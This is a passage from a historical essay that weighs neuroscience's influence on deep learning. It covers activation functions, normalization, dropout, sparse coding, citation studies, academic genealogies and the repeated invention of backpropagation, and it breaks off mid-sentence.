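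They argued mathematically that rectifiers keep error signals from fading. They worried that the zero slope of inactive units might block learning, so they also tested softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier that never quite reaches zero. Without pretraining, the rectifier had a lower error rate than softplus on all four of their image collections. It also beat the hyperbolic tangent, the usual S-shaped function at the time, with an error rate of 16.4% versus 19.3% on images of toys and 1.43% versus 1.57% on handwritten digits.

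Rectifier networks resemble the brain only loosely. About half the units in a newly initialised network are active, far more than the 4% estimated for the brain. Glorot and colleagues could force more units to zero, but accuracy began to fall when more than about 85% were inactive. They also made half the units output negative values to keep the average activity near zero. They acknowledge at the start of their paper that the logistic function is more biologically plausible than the hyperbolic tangent but works less well.

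Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who designed AlexNet, gave no biological reason for using rectifiers. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted in 2017), they credited Nair and Hinton and ranked the rectifier as the most important of the network's new or unusual features. A small test network with rectifiers reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents. The designers added that the older units would not have let them experiment with networks as large as AlexNet.

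### What replaced the rectifier

Most language models have since moved to smoother functions. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, which multiplies the input by the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below that input. An input of 3 gives almost 3, an input of 1 gives 0.84 and an input of −1 gives −0.16. BERT and the early GPT models used GELU.

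Many later models, including Meta's Llama and DeepSeek-V3, use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, described in 2020. It computes two weighted sums, a and b, from the same inputs:

output = b × a ÷ (1 + e^(−a))

If b is 3 and a is 2, the output is about 5.3. If a is −4, the output is only about −0.2, so a acts as a gate that lets b through or holds it back. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of such units and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Both GELU and SwiGLU can output negative values, but a firing rate cannot be negative, so these functions are less like neurons than the rectifier they replaced. Some models still use rectifiers, though. Nvidia's Nemotron-4, for example, squares the rectifier's output.

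### Normalization in the visual cortex

In 1992 David Heeger proposed that each cell in the visual cortex divides its own input by the combined input of a group of cells:

response = input² ÷ (constant² + sum of input² over the group)

His later model of attention with John Reynolds uses the same principle. The formula explained why a cell's response levels off as an image gains contrast, and why it levels off at a lower value if the image has the wrong orientation for that cell. Because of that lower value, the cell can't simply have reached its maximum firing rate. Suppose two cells receive inputs of 4 and 2 from a faint bar and the constant is 5. Their responses are 16 ÷ 45 = 0.36 and 4 ÷ 45 = 0.09. With ten times the contrast, the inputs are 40 and 20, and the responses are 0.79 and 0.20. The responses have grown much less than the inputs, but the first cell still responds four times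 as strongly as the second, so the pair continues to indicate the bar's orientation.

AlexNet used a similar operation, local response normalization. Each unit divides its activity by a quantity that depends on the units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps:

output = activity ÷ (2 + 0.0001 × sum of activity² over five maps)^0.75

The five maps are the unit's own and two on either side. A unit with an activity of 100 has an output of about 44 if its neighbours are inactive, and 23 if they are all as active as it is. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that this implements "a form of lateral inhibition inspired by the type found in real neurons", in which active cells suppress their neighbours. They did not cite Heeger, but they compared their scheme with the one Jarrett's group had used. Jarrett's group said that theirs was inspired by models from computational neuroscience.

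Neuroscience clearly influenced machine learning here, and the operation resembles the biological finding. However, the order of the feature maps is arbitrary and has no biological meaning, so a unit's "neighbours" are whichever detectors are next to it in the computer's memory. Normalization lowered AlexNet's error by 1.4 percentage points when the network had one guess and by 1.2 points when it had five. It also lowered the error of a four-layer network on a smaller collection of photographs from 13% to 11%.

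In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tested local response normalization in a deeper network and found that it used memory and time without improving accuracy. The five-guess error was 10.5% with normalization and 10.4% without it. Designers soon stopped using the technique.

### Batch and layer normalization

The method that took over had a statistical motivation. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which adjusts each unit's input using its mean and variance over the group of examples that the network is currently training on:

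output = scale × (input − mean) ÷ √(variance + small constant) + shift

The network learns the scale and shift. If a unit's inputs for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed batch normalization because each layer has to keep adapting as training changes the layers before it, and they thought steadier inputs would make this easier. Their network matched the accuracy of an earlier one in a fourteenth of the training steps, and they found that it no longer needed local response normalization. Their explanation was probably wrong or at least incomplete. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT made the inputs unsteady again after normalization, and the network still trained well. They argued that batch normalization helps by making the error change more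 smoothly as the weights change.

Batch normalization is awkward for text, because its results depend on which other examples are in the group. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton proposed layer normalization, which instead calculates the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example. They wanted a method that worked in recurrent networks and with groups of any size, and the transformer adopted it a year later. Many current language models use a cheaper version that Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich published in 2019:

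output = scale × input ÷ √(average of input² over the layer + small constant)

Squaring both sides gives an equation of the same form as Heeger's, so a language model normalizes much as Heeger proposed the visual cortex does. However, Zhang and Sennrich arrived at their formula by dropping the mean subtraction from layer normalization to save time, so they and Heeger reached similar formulas independently. The methods are similar enough that in 2016 Mengye Ren and colleagues described batch normalization, layer normalization and Heeger's equation as members of one family.

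Even normalization may be replaceable. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues, including Kaiming He and LeCun, replaced the normalization layers of transformers with an S-shaped function applied to each value separately. The altered models performed about as well as the originals or slightly better, usually without other adjustments. If other groups find the same in the largest models, keeping activity within a range may matter more than competition between units.

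### How dropout works

A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, traced part of this problem to units that help only in combination with several particular other units. Such combinations may suit the training data by chance. Their remedy was to switch off each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network saw an example, so that no unit could rely on another being present:

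output in training = activity × r, where r is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0

After training, all the units are present, and the program multiplies their outgoing weights by p to compensate. Suppose two units would contribute 1 and 3 to the next unit's input, and p is 0.5. In training, the total is 0, 1, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so it averages 2. After training, the halved contributions also add up to 2. Dropout therefore approximates the average of a huge number of networks that share their weights, but requires running only one.

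Dropout reduced errors substantially in early tests. On handwritten digits, the best standard network without special tricks had made 160 errors in 10,000. Applying dropout to the hidden units and limiting the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. In speech recognition, the error rate fell from 22.7% to 19.7%, and on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet it fell from 48.6% to 42.4%. AlexNet also used dropout.

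### Where dropout came from

In a 2024 essay for The Transmitter, Anthony Zador wrote that dropout was inspired by the brain's use of random processes and mimics "the occasional misfiring of neurons". DeepMind researchers similarly wrote in a 2017 review that random firing motivated the method, citing Hinton's 2012 paper.

That paper discusses biology only in its last paragraph, which describes "an intriguing similarity" between dropout and an evolutionary theory of sexual reproduction by Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues. Sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, but a gene that has to work with a random half of another parent's genes can't depend on a large set of partners, so it must be useful in many combinations. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) instead present the similarity as "a motivation for dropout". They add a comparison with conspiracies,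 in which ten plots by five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. Their section on motivation doesn't mention noise in the brain.

Hinton gave yet another account when he answered questions on Reddit in 2014. He had noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing, and guessed that this was to stop them from working together to defraud it. He said this made him realise removing a different random set of neurons for each example would prevent conspiracies. The bank makes a neat story, but Hinton may well have had several sources for the idea.

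Hinton connected dropout with the brain early on. In a 2012 talk, "Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning", he discussed why cortical neurons send spikes at random times when precise timing could carry more information. But he used dropout to explain the neurons, not the other way round. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) also supports the view that dropout came before the neural explanation. It says nobody had explained dropout in terms of the brain, then offers an explanation based on firing patterns. This overlooks Hinton's talk and DeepMind's remark, but the claim would be odd if the brain had been dropout's recognised source.

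Present evidence does not show that the idea for dropout came from the study of the brain. The resemblance is also weak, because neurons are noisy all the time, whereas dropout stops when training ends. Engineers were already close to the idea. Srivastava and colleagues present dropout as an extension of denoising autoencoders, networks from 2008 that learn to restore inputs with some values deleted. Hinton and colleagues also call it an extreme form of bagging, a statistical method from 1996 that averages models trained on different random selections of the data.

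### Dropout in language models

The original transformer used dropout at a rate of 10%, as did BERT and GPT-2. Developers of large language models now usually leave it out of the main training run. A model trained only once on most of its text has little chance to memorise it, so dropout is less useful. Google, for example, used no dropout in PaLM's main training in 2022, but used a rate of 10% for most later training on smaller datasets.

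In 2025 Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning at Stanford tested this practice on models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Among models trained on their text only once, those trained without dropout did better on later tests of grammar, question answering and inference. But dropout could return if developers run short of new text. In 2023 Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that dropout helped considerably when a model was trained on the same text many times, while most other standard remedies did not.

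### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Sparse coding began as an attempt to explain the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had recorded. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had long argued that the brain should represent a scene with as few active neurons as possible. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested whether this goal could account for simple cells, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Their program described each small patch of a photograph as a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient, and looked for the features and coefficients with the lowest cost:

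cost = sum of (pixel − reconstructed pixel)² + λ × sum of penalties on the coefficients

The first term favors accuracy and the second favors sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero. λ sets the balance between them, and the description with the lower total is better. Suppose the penalty is the coefficient's absolute value. One description of a patch uses a single feature with a coefficient of 2 and leaves a squared error of 0.1. Another uses four features, each with a coefficient of 1, and has no error. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 0.4, so the sparse description is better. If λ is 0.01, they are 0.12 and 0.04, so the accurate description has the lower total.

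Olshausen and Field trained the program on patches from photographs of natural scenes. The program had no built-in information about edges, but its features, which started out random, became small, slanted edge detectors that closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, could not explain these receptive fields because it finds patterns that spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field's result is still one of the best explanations of why the visual cortex detects edges.

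Statisticians developed part of sparse coding at the same time. Robert Tibshirani published the lasso in 1996, which fits an equation to data by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. Scott Chen and David Donoho developed a nearly identical method for signals, and seismologists had used similar penalties since the 1970s. If the features are fixed and the penalty is the absolute value, finding the coefficients in sparse coding is the same problem as the lasso. Unlike these methods, Olshausen and Field's method also learned the features.

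Sparse coding was then used briefly in deep learning. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, used sparse features learned without labels to recognise objects, and others used sparsity in pretraining. Glorot and colleagues credited Olshausen and Field with introducing sparsity into computational neuroscience, and argued that rectifiers achieve it more fully because they produce exact zeros. But Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016), in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in 2011, noted recent results suggesting that pretraining added little once a network had suitable nonlinear functions. Sparse pretraining fell out of use along with Boltzmann machines.

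### Sparse autoencoders

The idea returned as a way to study finished networks. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a pattern over many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It takes a vector of activity from inside the model, converts it into a much longer list of features using rectified units, and reconstructs the original vector from that list. Its training minimises

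cost = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature activities

This is Olshausen and Field's objective with activity vectors in place of images, except that a network calculates the coefficients in a single step instead of searching for the best ones. The influence can be traced through a 2021 paper by Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and LeCun, which applied sparse coding to the activity of transformers. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 units in a small model into more than 4,000 features, many with a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. A year later they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

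Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders declined in 2025. In March, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods on more than 100 classification tasks. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they learned substantially different features, which suggests that autoencoders do not simply uncover a fixed set of features in the model.

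Researchers still use the method. DeepMind released a new collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Anthropic used related networks, called transcoders, to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and in February 2026 it used sparse features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Sparse autoencoders seem to be most useful for suggesting what might be going on inside a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for. They are less reliable for measuring something already specified.

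### Biological sources and later justifications

Of these techniques, sparse coding has the strongest claim to have come from brain research. Olshausen and Field were trying to explain particular cells, and their objective survives almost unchanged in sparse autoencoders. Engineers could have obtained much of the mathematics from the lasso, but the neuroscientists' version, unlike the lasso, learned its features. Local response normalization also came from biology, by its designers' own account, but it was useful for only a few years. Batch and layer normalization worked better, and their inventors gave statistical and practical reasons for them.

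The rectifier started as a model of neurons, and Bengio's group cited neuroscience when it argued for using rectifiers in deep networks. By then, Jarrett's experiments and Nair and Hinton's derivation had already given other reasons to use them, so biology probably made rectifiers more appealing but wasn't essential to their adoption. Dropout was linked to the brain only after it had been developed. If biology inspired it at all, the inspiration came from evolutionary theory.

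Few of these biological ideas are still used to build the largest language models. Most of these models replace the plain rectifier with another activation function, omit local response normalization, and do not use dropout in their main training. Researchers still use sparse coding, but mainly to understand the models.

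## What citation counts show

Conclusions drawn from the history of individual methods depend on which methods one examines. A citation count can cover many thousands of papers, so nobody can keep only the cases that suit an argument. But it includes only the sources that papers cite, and the result depends heavily on how the papers are sorted into fields.

### How to measure the flow between fields

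Researchers measure how much AI draws on neuroscience by sorting papers into fields, usually using journals, keywords or a trained classifier, and counting the references from AI papers to neuroscience papers. They also have to correct for size because both fields have grown enormously, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 10,000 | 100,000 |
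| AI papers that cite neuroscience | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| References in all AI papers | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| References to neuroscience | 1,500 (0.75%) | 8,000 (0.2%) |
| Neuroscience's share of all scientific papers | 1.5% | 2% |

The number of AI papers that cite neuroscience has quadrupled, but their share has fallen from 5% to 2%. The last row allows a further correction:

citation strength = share of references that go to a field ÷ the field's share of all papers

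A strength of 1 means that AI researchers cite neuroscience as often as they would if they picked references at random from all of science. In the example, the strength falls from 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5 to 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1. Depending on the measure, it would be true to say that the influence of neuroscience has quadrupled or that it has fallen by four-fifths.

Classifying papers by field is harder than counting their citations. Web of Science, a widely used citation index, lists the journal *Neural Computation* under both AI and neuroscience. The journal published the LSTM paper in 1997 and one of Hinton's 2006 papers on pretraining. A study that relies on these categories could therefore count a citation of the LSTM paper as evidence of neuroscience's influence. It could also easily miss the perceptron, which Rosenblatt published in a psychology journal, and Hopfield's network, which appeared in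 a journal covering all the sciences.

Grouping papers into clusters by topic avoids some of these problems. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* uses citations between clusters to distinguish research areas that mostly cite their own work from those that link other areas. The Transmitter's *What a bird’s-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes a map of 175 such clusters, most of which draw on one another. Extending a map like this to AI would show which parts of neuroscience AI researchers cite, whereas a total for the whole field combines citations to work on the visual cortex with citations to work on the chemistry of synapses.

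### What passes between AI and neuroscience

In a 2026 citation analysis in The Transmitter, Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra found that the link between neuroscience and AI is growing but remains narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, and much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work, although many of AI's founding ideas were attempts to borrow from the brain.

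DeepLabCut is an AI tool that tracks animals' movements automatically. A neuroscientist who uses it to follow a mouse will cite AI research, but that citation is not evidence about whether the mouse's brain resembles a neural network. According to an essay in The Transmitter, the term "NeuroAI" often excludes such tools, because using AI to analyse brain data is much like using it to study proteins. Counting these tools can make the flow from AI to neuroscience look much larger.

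Duarte's result therefore gives Gershman less support than it might seem to. Gershman argues that ideas went mostly from AI to neuroscience, and his best examples, such as the prediction-error theory of dopamine, are theories. If most of the citations counted were to tools, neuroscience papers could cite AI heavily even if neuroscientists had never taken a theory from it. Testing his claim would require counting references to theories separately from references to software.

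AI papers that cite neuroscience mostly cite classical concepts. This fits the history of convolutional networks, which used findings from around 1960, and Zador and colleagues' admission that the neuroscience guiding AI is often decades old. Citations to old findings can increase because more people are writing about AI, even if recent brain research has not become more useful to it.

The Transmitter published two commentaries on the analysis. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, because people also carry ideas between the fields. The other argues that neuroscience has a substantial presence in AI because the absolute number of neuro-inspired papers is rising. This is a reasonable objection to relying on shares alone. In the invented example, 2,000 papers are a lot of research even though they are only 2% of the total, and AI might have grown for reasons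 that didn't make them less important.

The absolute number of neuro-inspired papers shows how much of this work exists. It is less useful for deciding whether neuroscience drives AI, because that depends on how much the work contributes compared with everything else. A paper on capsules counts as much as a paper on convolutional networks, although only convolutional networks became standard. A paper's share of the total doesn't measure its importance either, since one good paper can matter more than a thousand others.

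### AI's references to other fields

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Morgan Frank, Dashun Wang, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan traced citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. They used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index of papers and their references, and corrected for the size of each field. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. Social scientists did not cite AI in proportion to its growing output.

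Their results fit the view that AI became an engineering discipline with its own literature, but they are only indirect evidence about neuroscience's influence. Microsoft's index classed neuroscience as a subfield, so a comparison of broad fields doesn't show it separately.

Research on language processing is more informative about psychology. For *We Are Who We Cite* (2023), Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues examined about 77,000 papers on language processing, with 3.1 million references to other papers and 1.8 million citations from them. Less than 8% of the references went to linguistics, and less than 3% to psychology. Most went to computer science. Wahle and colleagues summarised the spread with an index:

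diversity = 1 − sum of (each field's share of the references)²

If all the references go to one field, the index is 0. If they are split equally among four fields, it is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If 80% go to computer science and 5% to each of four other fields, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01) = 0.35. For language processing, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value in the period.

The falling index makes it hard to argue that psychology or linguistics has increasingly influenced language models. But it doesn't prove that researchers lost interest in other fields. In 1980 there were few papers on language processing to cite, and now there are tens of thousands. Researchers who used as much psychology as before would still give it a smaller share of their references if they also had to cite many more competing programs.

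Researchers also cite mostly recent work. In 2023 Janvijay Singh and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing and found that about 62% of the works cited were from the previous five years and only about 17% were more than ten years old. A field with these habits will rarely cite Hebb or Hubel and Wiesel, even if it still uses their ideas. Recent influence should be easier to detect in citations, so a low share of references to neuroscience is better evidence against recent influence than against old influence.

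### What the "AI" label includes

The Picower Institute, a neuroscience institute at MIT, reported that by February 2020, more than 1,680 papers that Web of Science tagged as relevant to AI had cited more than 200 papers by its current faculty. The institute says the figures show that the work mattered to AI, but admits that they can't show how its influence compares with anyone else's. They also can't show whether the influence was growing, because they don't include the total number of AI papers.

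"Relevant to AI" covers several kinds of work. Many of the citations went to Emery Brown's statistical methods for decoding neural activity. In 1998 Brown and Matthew Wilson used a rat's neural activity to estimate its position, reducing the error from 30 centimetres to 8. Engineers use such methods in devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm. This work is valuable, but it applies statistics to the brain rather than taking a principle of intelligence from it.

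Another frequently cited paper, which Mriganka Sur co-wrote in 2001, proposed that robots should develop their abilities through experience, as animals do. About 200 AI-related papers had cited it, roughly an eighth of the institute's total. The proposal came from a conference to which roboticists had invited Sur because he had shown that a young ferret's auditory cortex would learn to process visual input if it lost its usual input. The invitation is good evidence that a finding about the brain reached engineers, but a study of their robots would be needed to show whether any worked better as a result.

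Many other studies of "AI and neuroscience" measure how much neuroscientists use AI. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025) sampled about 50,000 papers from the OpenAlex index. It compared neuroscience papers from 2001 to 2022 that mentioned AI terms with a control search for neuroscience in general. The control corrects for the growth of neuroscience, but the study tracks AI's spread into brain research, so an increase would not show whether brain research had improved AI.

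Some citation studies define AI in a way that assumes the direction of influence. In a study of how AI spread across the sciences, Floriana Gargiulo defined it as a set of tools "developed by computer scientists and mathematicians and applied in other disciplines". She found AI terms in 2.7 million of 139 million abstracts, then kept the 1.1 million papers that appeared between 1970 and 2017 in journals indexed by Web of Science. To measure the distance between two disciplines, she compared how often papers cite both with how often they would by chance. For example, if 10% of papers cite one discipline and 5% cite another, 0.5% would cite both by chance. If 2% do, the disciplines are closer than their sizes would suggest. This method works well for tracing where AI tools are used, but the study's definition of AI keeps it from showing what AI took from other disciplines.

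### Courtesy, textbooks and causes

A citation doesn't necessarily mean that the cited work had any influence. In a 2022 study, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about particular references in their papers. The authors said that 54% of those references had influenced them little or not at all. References to very highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence, so famous findings may deserve a larger share of their citations than obscure ones do. In a 2015 study of 465 citations in research on language, Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni judged that only about 15% involved using or extending the cited work.

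Authors can also cite neuroscientists for reasons unrelated to the brain. The AlexNet paper cites an article by the vision researchers Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo when it discusses the shortcomings of small image collections. The article appeared in a computational biology journal, so an automatic count might record the citation as an influence from biology.

Citation counts can be misleading. DeepMind's two Atari papers used the same basic replay method, but only the later one cited brain research, so their citations would suggest that neuroscience's contribution had grown from nothing. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules would also count as a successful transfer from neuroscience, although they made little difference to the model's score.

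Citation counts understate the influence of old ideas, because authors stop citing them once they reach the textbooks. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Nobody needs to cite McCulloch and Pitts to use an artificial neuron. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, cites no psychology or neuroscience, so a citation count would show no contribution from either field. That estimate seems about right for the transformer's attention mechanism but too low for the network as a whole.

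One remedy is to follow references through several papers. The AlexNet paper cites LeCun's 1989 network, LeCun's paper cites Fukushima, and Fukushima cites Hubel and Wiesel. But this method needs a rule for how much credit to pass on at each step. If every paper divided its credit equally among 20 references, LeCun's paper would get 1/20 of AlexNet's credit, Fukushima's 1/400, and Hubel and Wiesel's 1/8,000. The last figure depends on the rule and the length of the chain, not on how much research on the visual cortex contributed to AlexNet.

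Even a citation of essential work can't show what would have happened without that work. In an extreme case, von Neumann's 1945 plan for a computer cites only McCulloch and Pitts, so anyone relying on citation counts would credit the whole design to brain research.

### Advisers and students

Academic genealogies could show some of what citations miss, since people learn habits and ideas from their advisers that they never cite. The largest relevant source is Neurotree, a website started by Stephen David and Ben Hayden. Volunteers supply its information. According to *Tracing neuroscience's family tree to track its growth* (David, 2025), Neurotree has grown from about 500 neuroscientists to 150,000, and a wider project now covers more than 800,000 researchers in over 50 fields.

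David measured the influence of seven fields on neuroscientists by counting the mentoring links between each neuroscientist and prominent historical figures in those fields. Influence is the inverse of the number of links, so one link counts as 1, two as a half and three as a third. By this measure, mathematics and physics have become more important in the academic ancestry of new neuroscientists, and chemistry and philosophy less so. This fits Gershman's point that neuroscience imported many of its theories, although mathematicians can also influence a field by teaching its researchers to analyse data. David's method doesn't measure what neuroscience gave to AI, but somebody could apply it to the academic ancestry of AI researchers.

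The results of an academic genealogy would need careful interpretation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised the attention mechanism for translation, studied under Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had done postdoctoral research with Michael Jordan, whose doctoral adviser was the psychologist David Rumelhart. Bahdanau is three links from Rumelhart, so a genealogy would show psychology as a fairly strong influence on him. But Bahdanau attributes the mechanism to a problem in machine translation and his memories of school exercises. His training may well explain why he was working with neural networks, but not how he came up with the attention mechanism.

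A genealogy can also miss an influence. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton, which connects him with the San Diego psychologists, but he wasn't a student of Fukushima. Research on the visual cortex influenced his networks through published work, as his citation of the neocognitron shows.

Academic genealogies are better at showing where an influence was possible. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, took his doctorate with Eleanor Maguire, who studied the hippocampus, so he certainly knew that research before DeepMind used experience replay. But his training doesn't prove that DeepMind chose the method because of that research.

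In 2018, Jean Liénard, David and colleagues studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had both doctoral and postdoctoral mentors. Those who trained with mentors in different specialities and combined the mentors' expertise were more likely to succeed in academia. This suggests that people carry ideas from one laboratory to another. But ambitious or talented researchers may be more likely to seek out varied training, so the study can't show that the training caused their success.

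To test neuroscience's influence on AI this way, researchers would need to compare people who entered machine learning from neuroscience with similar people from physics or computer science, including those whose projects failed. They could check whether the former neuroscientists designed different algorithms and whether those algorithms worked better. The wider genealogy project would help because it already links researchers to their publications and grants, but much of the work on recent AI systems happened in companies, where nobody records who learned what from a colleague.

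## Whether deep learning would have arisen without the brain as a model

Nobody can observe how machine learning would have developed without brain research, so the most direct evidence is independent invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so the telephone would have arrived soon even without one of them. But both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, so the coincidence doesn't show that the telephone could have been invented without the telegraph. Similarly, if two people independently invent the same network after reading Hebb, that doesn't show that the network could have been invented without brain research.

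It also helps to know whether the ingredients of deep learning were already available, and whether anyone else had a strong reason to combine them. Those ingredients are a model with several layers, a way to train all the layers together, a lot of data and fast computers.

### Backpropagation outside neural networks

Engineers first used the backward calculation to steer aircraft and rockets. Henry Kelley published a version in 1960 for finding the best flight path, and Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus developed similar methods soon afterwards. Suppose a vehicle keeps 90% of its speed from one second to the next, and an engineer can choose the thrust in each second. An extra unit of thrust in the last second adds 1 to the final speed. The same unit adds 0.9 if applied one second earlier, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if applied two seconds earlier. The engineer works backwards from the end, multiplying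 by 0.9 at each step, and then adjusts every thrust in the direction that improves the result. Backpropagation is the same method with layers in place of seconds and weights in place of thrusts. *Backstory of backpropagation*, a historical essay, concludes that control theory "practically compels us" to find the algorithm.

Schmidhuber (2022) points out in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that the control engineers passed derivatives only from each stage to the one before, so their method did not cover connections that skip a stage. They were also trying to find the best controls for an aircraft whose equations they already knew, whereas a neural network has to learn its equations from examples.

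In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method of backpropagation in his master's thesis. He wanted to know how much the small rounding errors in a long computation affect its final result, and he used the method to calculate the rate at which the result changes with every intermediate number. His description was mathematically complete, but he wrote the thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and didn't promote the method as a way to get gradients with little computation. Griewank (2012) writes in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the work had little resonance until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

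People in other fields kept finding the same method or something close to it.

| Inventor | Approximate date | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | Early 1960s | Finding the best flight path |
| Gerardi Ostrowski | 1965 | Modelling chemical processes |
| Gary Hachtel and colleagues | 1960s | Designing electronic circuits |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | Estimating rounding errors |
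| Paul Werbos | 1971 | Building a mathematical model of intelligence |
| Bert Speelpenning | 1980 | Generating efficient computer code |
| David Rumelhart | 1982 | Training networks that model cognition |
| Andreas Griewank | 1987 | Optimising functions of many variables |

The backward method was invented so many times because it saves so much computation. The obvious way to get a gradient is to nudge each number in turn and rerun the whole calculation, which takes a million and one runs for a model with a million weights. The backward method gives all million rates of change with a small multiple of the computation in one run. For calculations with only additions and multiplications, Griewank puts the total at three times the multiplications of one run. Anyone with many numbers to adjust and one result to improve has a reason to look for such a method.

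The algorithm would therefore have existed by the 1980s even if nobody had ever modelled a neuron. It is much less clear that anyone would have used it to train a layered learning machine. Of the people in the table, only Werbos and Rumelhart seem to have set out to do that, and both were trying to understand the mind. In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari had proposed training many-layered networks by gradient descent, and he and a student trained two layers of a five-layer network, but he too worked on artificial neurons. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of these methods, credits the popularity of backpropagation mainly to Rumelhart and his colleagues.

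### Werbos, Freud and the on-off neuron

Paul Werbos says he got the idea for backpropagation from Sigmund Freud. Freud proposed that when A leads to B, the mind forms an association from A to B. If B then acquires an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A, in proportion to the size of the charge and the strength of the association. Backpropagation sends error signals back through a network's connections by the same rule. In Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalls that the method began as Freud's idea, then became an algorithm and then mathematics.

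Werbos was speaking about 50 years later, but he had told much the same story in a 1993 interview, when he traced the idea to an article he published in 1968. If he is right, an idea from psychology came before one invention of backpropagation and influenced it. The case for neuroscience is weaker, because although Freud had trained as a neurologist, his psychic energy was a speculation about the mind, not a finding about nerve cells. Werbos's first successful uses of the method were also in statistics. He put it into software at MIT for fitting economic models, and he used it in his 1974 thesis to forecast nationalism and political assimilation. Werbos (1988), in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, places the method's roots in numerical analysis and statistics.

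The accepted model of the neuron may even have delayed backpropagation. Gradients require units whose output changes smoothly, but McCulloch and Pitts's neurons are either on or off. Werbos showed Marvin Minsky recordings from a physiology textbook in which neurons fired in volleys of varying strength. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was an on-off device, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it. Hinton met the same objection in the 1980s. His students refused to program backpropagation because biological neurons could not send each other real numbers, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

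*Backstory of backpropagation* ranks the on-off neuron second among the likely reasons backpropagation was delayed, after bad luck. It can't be the whole explanation. Bernard Widrow, who said he was doing engineering, not modelling nature, also kept on-off units, and Rosenblatt's 1962 book already included units with continuous outputs.

Werbos's experience also weakens the argument that an invention must be close once its ingredients exist. He showed the algorithm to Larry Ho, a Harvard professor who had written a standard textbook on optimal control with Bryson. Few people knew the necessary mathematics better, yet Werbos recalls Ho telling him that the algorithm would not work "in a million years".

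### Layered models from statistics

Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, trained networks with many layers from 1965 onwards. In the best-known version of their method, each unit takes two inputs, x and y, and computes a polynomial:

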